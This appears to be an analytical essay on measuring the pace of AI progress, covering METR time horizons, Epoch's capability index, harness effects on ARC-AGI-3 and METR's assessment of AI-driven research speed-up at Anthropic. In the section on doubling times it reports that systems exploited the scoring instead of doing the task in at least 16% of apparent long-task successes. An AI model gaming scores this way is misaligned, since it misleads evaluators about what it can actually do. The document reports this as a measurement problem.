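The third method fits the trend without assigning Mythos Preview a specific horizon. For an ordinary score, the fit calculates how probable that exact value is under a proposed line. For Mythos Preview, it calculates how probable any value of 16 hours or more is. This makes lines that pass well below 16 hours in April unlikely, while barely penalizing lines above it. The resulting line is the same as if Mythos Preview had scored about 22 hours.

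The first two methods nearly agree because the line through the other four systems had already reached 15.4 hours in April. They would diverge if more systems reached the limit. For example, if METR had kept its old tasks and also recorded new leaders in June and September as 16 hours, treating all three results as exact would lengthen the doubling time to 4.2 months. The test's limit would cause this apparent slowdown. The two extra results would hardly move the line if they were treated as lower bounds, because it is already well above 16 hours on both dates.

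METR's log of new horizons ended with Mythos Preview on 8 May and still had no later entry in early September. Its November update used longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly 40 hours, which is close to the first two forecasts for September but doesn't rule out the third, since most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Faisal gives no horizon for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led the ECI according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

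Another way around the limit is to measure the horizon at a higher success rate. The AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that horizons at an 80% success rate were still well below the upper limit of METR's old tasks. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, well within the tasks' range. This works if the 80% trend is the one of interest, or if it runs parallel to the 50% trend, as it has so far in METR's data.

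Forecasters also estimate missing horizons from other scores. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Using it for an untested system assumes that the same relation holds for untested systems as for tested ones. The relation also holds partly by construction, because Epoch AI includes METR's horizons among the 59 benchmarks it uses to calculate the ECI.

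Missing results also affect METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR averages only the successful attempts at each task, but someone who gives up after five hours would probably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the correction raised early and late horizons by similar proportions. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for hard tasks too short relative to those for easy ones and could change the doubling time.

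### One system, two scores

A change in how testers run a benchmark can be harder to notice than a missing score, because the series can be complete yet mix two kinds of measurement.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same system. The scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects an AI system to a test. The Standard harness lets a system carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the system's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the system can reuse earlier work. Since ARC Prize reported both results together, the 37.2-point difference can't be progress over time.

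Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The 92.1-point gap can be divided as follows:

**99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2**

The first bracket is the change over time, comparing two systems under the same harness. The second is the change in measurement, comparing the same system under two harnesses.

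A modeller can't subtract the same harness effect from every score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and compressing its history. If the same tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23%. The harness effect would then be about 16 points for Sol, compared with 37 for Astra, and the change over time under the richer harness would be about 77 points instead of 55.

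Mixing harnesses can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.16% under the official conditions. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that the same system scored 99.95% with the Strands Agents harness. Under the Standard harness, the best score of these two systems doubles between July and September. Using the best reported harness for each system, the series is flat at almost 100%. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort, including none, so that version of the test can measure little further improvement.

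### Two histories with the same public scores

Developers also have systems that the public never sees, or sees only months later. In two hypothetical histories from September 2025 to September 2026, companies release the same systems on the same dates with the same scores, and the public frontier rises by 14 points. The best unreleased system is always 2 points ahead of the best public one in the first history, while in the second that lead grows from 2 points to 9. The most capable systems in existence therefore improve by 14 points in the first history and 21 in the second.

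A smoother calculates its estimate from the public dates and scores, which are identical, so it gives the same curve and the same uncertainty band for both histories. More public testing wouldn't help, however precise it was. In Bayesian terms, the scores are equally probable under both histories, so

**posterior odds = prior odds × 1**

Someone who thought the first history was twice as likely beforehand should still think so after seeing every public score. A model of release decisions could make one history more probable, for instance by assuming that companies with a large internal lead release sooner. But that result would depend on the assumed rule, which the public scores alone can't test.

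Publicly available AI improved by 14 points in both histories, which differ only when all existing systems are counted. Anyone claiming a trend therefore needs to specify whether it describes the frontier of publicly available systems or of all existing ones.

### Remedies and the data they need

Each problem has a remedy, but most remedies need information that the ten-row table doesn't contain.

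| Problem | Remedy | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers time releases by capability | Model the release decision together with capability | Dates on which systems were ready, with reasons for delays |
| Evaluators choose which systems to test | Test every system that meets a rule fixed in advance | A log of planned and abandoned tests, plus other scores for untested systems |
| Records include lucky errors | Retest each record-setter and use the second score | Fresh results with independent errors |
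| A system exceeds the test's range | Use a lower bound or add harder tasks | Individual passes and failures, and human times for longer tasks |
| The harness changes | Estimate the harness effect separately | Several systems tested under both harnesses |
| Developers keep systems unreleased | Include internal systems in the trend | Dated internal scores on the same tests |

Some of these data already exist. ARC Prize now reports both harnesses with clear labels. METR had access to Anthropic's internal results from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that including unreleased systems raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

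Developers could also publish a measure that isn't tied to product launches. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts text, and a base model is a system before the training that turns it into an assistant. A regular series that included systems still in development would reduce the dependence on release dates. It would still need to be linked to performance on real tasks, because better text prediction doesn't translate into ECI points at a known rate.

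Where the data don't exist, a modeller can repeat the fit under several assumptions about what is missing. Suppose the public frontier rose by 14 points in a year, and the lead of unreleased systems could plausibly have changed by anything from a 2-point fall to a 5-point rise. The frontier of all existing systems then rose by 12 to 19 points, before allowing for error in the public scores.

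## Whether sparse scores can show that progress has sped up

AI progress has sped up if the slope of the trend has increased. One surprisingly high score is weak evidence of a steeper slope, because a jump in level or a temporary deviation could produce the same score. The table shows what each of these three changes adds to the old trend line after it begins on date *k*.

| Event | Added to the old trend at date *t* | A year later |
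|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | *J* | The lead is the same |
| Lasting change of slope | *d* × (*t* − *k*) | The lead is still growing |
| Temporary deviation | *D* × e^(−(*t* − *k*)/*ℓ*) | The lead has mostly gone |

A lucky measurement error looks like a temporary deviation that has disappeared by the next release.

### One high score after a gap

OpenAI's o1-preview is a real example. The three systems above it in the ten-row table (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o) lie near a line that rises by 2.1 points a year. Extended to o1-preview's release, 122 days after GPT-4o's, the line reaches 128.8. o1-preview scored 135.9, about 7 points higher. These figures and the forecasts below are calculated directly from Epoch's July scores.

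On that day all three explanations fitted the score perfectly. They differed only in their forecasts for the next release, which turned out to be o1, 96 days later:

| Reading of o1-preview's score | Forecast for o1 |
|---|---|
| Lucky error, back to the old line | 129.4 |
| Gaussian process around the old line, half-year length scale | 133.6 |
| Jump in level | 136.5 |
| Random walk with wandering slope | 136.5 |
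| Broken line that bends at GPT-4o | 142.0 |

A continuous broken line can't jump, so the whole gap between the new score and the earlier trend appears as a change of slope. If the line bends at GPT-4o's release, the new slope is 23 points a year. If it bends 30 days before o1-preview, the new slope is 88 points a year and the fit is equally good, because one score can't determine both the date and the size of the change.

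The Gaussian process in the table has an exponential kernel and uses the old line as its mean, so it models the surprise as a deviation that fades. Increasing its length scale to ten years raises the forecast to 136.3, nearly the same as the forecast for a jump.

After a single new score, the estimate of how much progress has sped up depends mostly on the prior. A random walk with a randomly changing slope divides the gap between the score and its forecast among measurement error, level and slope, in proportions that depend on the model's settings. Suppose the level at GPT-4o's release has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the slope has one of 4 points a year. Suppose also that the score's error is 1.5 points, *q* (the yearly variance of random changes in the level) is 9, and *r* (the yearly variance of changes in the slope) is 64. These values are all invented. The new score then raises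 the estimated slope from 2.1 to 8.4 points a year, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The estimated slope is 6.5 if *r* is 9 instead, and 11.0 if *r* stays at 64 but *q* is zero, so that capability moves only through its slope.

o1 scored 142.7, which seemed to confirm the broken line. But the same line, extended to August 2025, forecast 156.8 for GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Much of the gain in late 2024 was a one-off, and it took another two releases for this to become clear.

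### Epoch's 90% speed-up

Epoch AI first tested the ECI for a speed-up on data up to December 2025 and reported that the best score had been growing about 90% faster since April 2024. For this test, Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 by accepting older systems with as few as three benchmark scores. That gave 149 systems, 17 of which had set a record.

Epoch fitted two straight lines, joined at a break date, to the 17 records. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope before that date was 8.3 points per year and the slope after it was 15.5, a ratio of 1.85.

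Epoch compared the broken line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that weigh closeness of fit against the number of parameters. Lower values are better, and BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily. The broken line lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which Epoch translates into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the broken line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The odds in favour of the bend are probably somewhat too high, because both measures count the break date as one ordinary parameter, and searching thousands of dates gives more chances to fit noise than an ordinary parameter does.

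The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Epoch considers the speed-up roughly simultaneous with OpenAI's release of the first reasoning systems, but even the latest date in the interval is more than three weeks before that release. The continuity requirement may explain the mismatch. If reasoning systems brought a jump in September 2024, a continuous line would have to steepen earlier to reach the new level. Epoch's method gives a 40% speed-up in October 2024 when applied to METR's time horizons.

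Epoch did not compare the broken line with a smooth exponential in this test. Its later comparison of candidate curves included a smooth exponential, along with a model that separates reasoning systems from others and allows both a jump and a change of slope.

### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI's September figures of 14 points a year for reasoning systems and 6 for the others come from that kind of split. Epoch counts every system up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later system as reasoning. It then fits one line to the 13 reasoning systems that set a record for their group and another to the ten non-reasoning systems that did the same.

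The two lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, the day the reasoning line begins. If the non-reasoning line had continued at its old slope until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the gap would have reached about 18 points. About a quarter would come from the initial jump and the rest from the difference in slope.

The slower slope, for non-reasoning models, depends heavily on GPT-4's score. Refitting the line to Epoch's ten non-reasoning scores reproduces Epoch's slope of 6.4 points a year. Leaving out GPT-4 raises that slope to 10.8 points a year and lowers the ratio of the faster slope to the slower one from 2.2 to 1.3. The initial jump hardly changes, at 4.9 points.

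GPT-4 has this much influence because it is alone at the far end of the 352-day gap. Leaving it out isn't obviously right, since it is the only record-setter that provides evidence about 2023. If its score is accurate, progress really was slow that year, but if the tests of the time overstated its ability by a few points, the slope was steeper and the later speed-up smaller. Epoch's longer series also covers this period. It starts before GPT-4, includes the rise of about 7 points from GPT-3.5, and has an early slope of 8.3.

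The scores are therefore fairly good evidence of a jump around the first reasoning systems. They also support a steeper slope afterwards, either a third steeper or more than twice as steep, depending on how GPT-4 is treated.

### How long a speed-up takes to detect

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues also tested their scale on synthetic data, because the true answer isn't known for real data. They built an acceleration into synthetic scores, checked whether the method found it, and concluded that it could detect rapid accelerations. This kind of test shows how a method performs when its assumptions hold, but not how often a real jump, a change in the mix of benchmarks or a lucky record would cause a false alarm, unless the synthetic data include those too.

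A calculation shows how much the possibility of a jump matters. Suppose a new record arrives every two months, the records scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and we know both the old trend of 14 points a year and the date of the change exactly. The table gives the time needed for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the change in slope excludes zero.

| New pace | Slope change only | Jump also possible |
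|---|---|---|
| 28 points a year | 4 months | 8 months |
| 21 points a year | 6 months | 12 months |

Allowing for a jump in level doubles the time needed to detect a speed-up, because the first new score then mostly determines the new level and only the later scores determine the slope. Anyone who announces a speed-up after four months is therefore assuming that there was no jump. Real cases take longer than the table suggests, because the old slope and the date of the change also have to be estimated.

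### Three doubling times from one series

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 196 days for all data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These equal 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, so growth since 2024 appears more than twice as fast as growth since 2019.

However, the windows overlap. All three include the systems released since 2024, so the rising sequence of slopes does not come from three separate measurements. A shorter window also contains fewer systems, which makes its slope less certain and more dependent on where the window starts.

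In the older set of METR horizons that Epoch AI reproduces, the start of 2024 was a low point. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, while Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes in August 2025. The horizon doubled every 160 days between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5, but every 119 days if the trend starts at Claude 3 Opus, so moving the start by less than four months raises the measured pace by about a third.

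A one-time jump would also shorten the estimated doubling time. If reasoning systems had doubled the horizon once in late 2024, on top of steady growth, growth would look faster in every window that spans the jump, and fastest in the shortest one.

Later scores have not settled whether progress has sped up. After METR's March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to a fifth, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. It also reports METR's finding that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the system had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Only recent systems have much success on tasks this long, so counting these false successes exaggerates recent growth.

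Growth was almost certainly faster after 2023 than before, since even the upper end of Metavert's interval is well below 196 days. The 89-day figure is much weaker evidence of a further speed-up in 2024.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

The best-known recent claim of a speed-up concerns one company. Anthropic tracks its own systems on the AECI, its version of the index, and reports a slope ratio:

**slope ratio = points a year after the break ÷ points a year before it**

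A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic publishes the ratio in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany each release. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the ratio at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7.

A single jump in capability can raise the ratio above 1 without a lasting change of slope. Suppose scores arrive every three months and capability always rises by 12 points a year, apart from one jump of 5 points halfway through the year after the break. A line through that year's five scores rises by 18 points a year, so the slope ratio is 1.5. If a second year of scores follows at the old pace, the ratio drops to 1.2. A recent jump and a recent speed-up can therefore produce the same ratio, and it takes later scores to tell them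 apart.

An unusually slow early period would also inflate the ratio. On METR's chart of the AECI, the later slope is 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace were actually 18 points a year, the same later slope would give a ratio of 1.6.

### METR's report of November 2026

METR published the most thorough study of this question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined unreleased systems' scores, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

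METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement draws on more than this fit and is less precise. Most of the staff involved think Anthropic now improves its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

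The overall range is wider than the statistical interval because the interval is calculated as if the method were correct. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more across the methods METR examined than the interval suggests. An interval that starts at 1.5 rules out an unchanged slope under one method, but there could still have been a jump which that method can't represent.

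METR lists the main reasons its estimate of the speed-up could be wrong in a summary reproduced in German by uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, if AI takes over more research tasks, or if the AECI has lagged behind growth in real-world impact. It may be too high if METR has given too little weight to causes other than AI, to the AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to verify, or to reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low.

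Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The full report METR submitted was about 100 pages long, according to thezvi. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

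Anthropic's public and private statements had already differed in emphasis. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

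### What the public scores show

Many people saw a jump at Claude Mythos Preview among Anthropic's released systems, but no other change in the pace of progress. thezvi was always sceptical of that reading but accepts that it was valid before METR published scores for internal systems.

Epoch's public scores allow a similar test with thirteen Anthropic systems from February 2024 to July 2026. Twelve of them beat the company's previous best, and the other, Claude Opus 5, fell just short. A line fitted to the first nine, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rises by 14.0 points a year. The next two releases, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, are 0.1 and 0.3 points above the extended line, which is no sign of a speed-up. The two after that, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, are 4.6 and 2.0 points above it.

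The next table shows four trends fitted to all 13 scores. The broken lines change slope on 1 October 2025 to match METR's comparison, and the jumps begin with Claude Fable 5.

| Trend | Pace before October 2025 | Pace after | Jump | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14.8 | 14.8 | None | 29 |
| Broken line | 13.2 | 18.0 | None | 20 |
| Straight line with a jump | 14.1 | 14.1 | 3.2 | 16 |
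| Broken line with a jump | 13.5 | 15.7 | 2.5 | 15 |

A jump fits slightly better than a change of slope, but it has an advantage because its date was chosen using the same scores. When the model allows a change of slope but no jump, the slope increases by 4.8 points a year, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 10. These public scores are therefore consistent with an unchanged pace and one jump, a pace that became about 1.4 times as fast, or a mixture of the two.

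### What the internal systems add

Anthropic gave METR scores for three recent unreleased systems, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including these scores raises the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9. The scores also help distinguish a jump from a change of slope. After a pure jump, later systems should improve at the old pace from the new level, but these improved faster. In thezvi's view, the scores rule out a single jump.

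A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is also possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. That ratio is within METR's interval but is a noticeably smaller speed-up than 1.9.

The internal scores could inflate the ratio because almost all of them come after the break and some are higher than public scores from the same date. The only older unreleased system that The Indian Express mentions dates from 2022, so the earlier slope comes mostly from public systems and the later one from a mixture of public and internal systems. dprkay notes two such higher scores, which exceed the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points. If systems with that advantage supplied the last two of five quarterly scores, they would add about 2 points a year to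 the later slope. The ratio would then be 1.9, whereas a like-for-like comparison would give about 1.8.

The choice of date also affects comparisons between public and internal systems. A system that finishes training in August might reach the public in October. At 29 points a year, two months of progress is almost 5 points, about the size of Claude Fable 5's gain on Epoch's scale. A fair comparison has to date both kinds of system by the same event.

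### Whether AI assistance caused the change

A steeper slope shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train systems. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, an estimate that Infobae describes as very uncertain. If the contributions add up, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without AI assistance Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

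That attribution comes from evidence other than the trend. In interviews, employees described using AI mostly as an assistant and seldom as an independent researcher. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal system made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

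The amount of code written is a more objective measure, but interpreting it requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

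A large gain in output can also lead to only a small gain in progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. With those shares, and everything else growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress would need to be 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast as before to produce METR's ratio of 1.9.

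The timing also counts against AI assistance as an explanation for faster progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's system card, in which the company says it interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and confirmed that they made them without significant help from AI. If the step at Mythos Preview accounts for part of the slope ratio, AI assistance did not cause that part. METR similarly thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later.

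nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a specific alternative. The speed-up of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's systems showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company therefore had one speed-up of roughly twofold, at different times. Few people credit AI assistance for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. They credit large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a system to reason by rewarding correct answers. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same method at scale a year later.

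This explanation broadly fits the public record, though the ratio of about 1.4 in Epoch's September scores is well short of twofold. It is also compatible with METR's finding on compute, since a company can get more out of reinforcement learning without its total training compute growing faster. Evidence from inside Anthropic could test it, but the company removed that kind of evidence.

Future scores could help separate the two explanations. If the main cause is a new training method that arrived late, the slope should change once and then stay constant. If the main cause is AI assistance, the slope should keep rising as each generation of systems helps more with the next. A further 50% increase from 29 points a year would add about 14 points a year. By the earlier calculation, detecting that increase would take four to eight months of regular releases.
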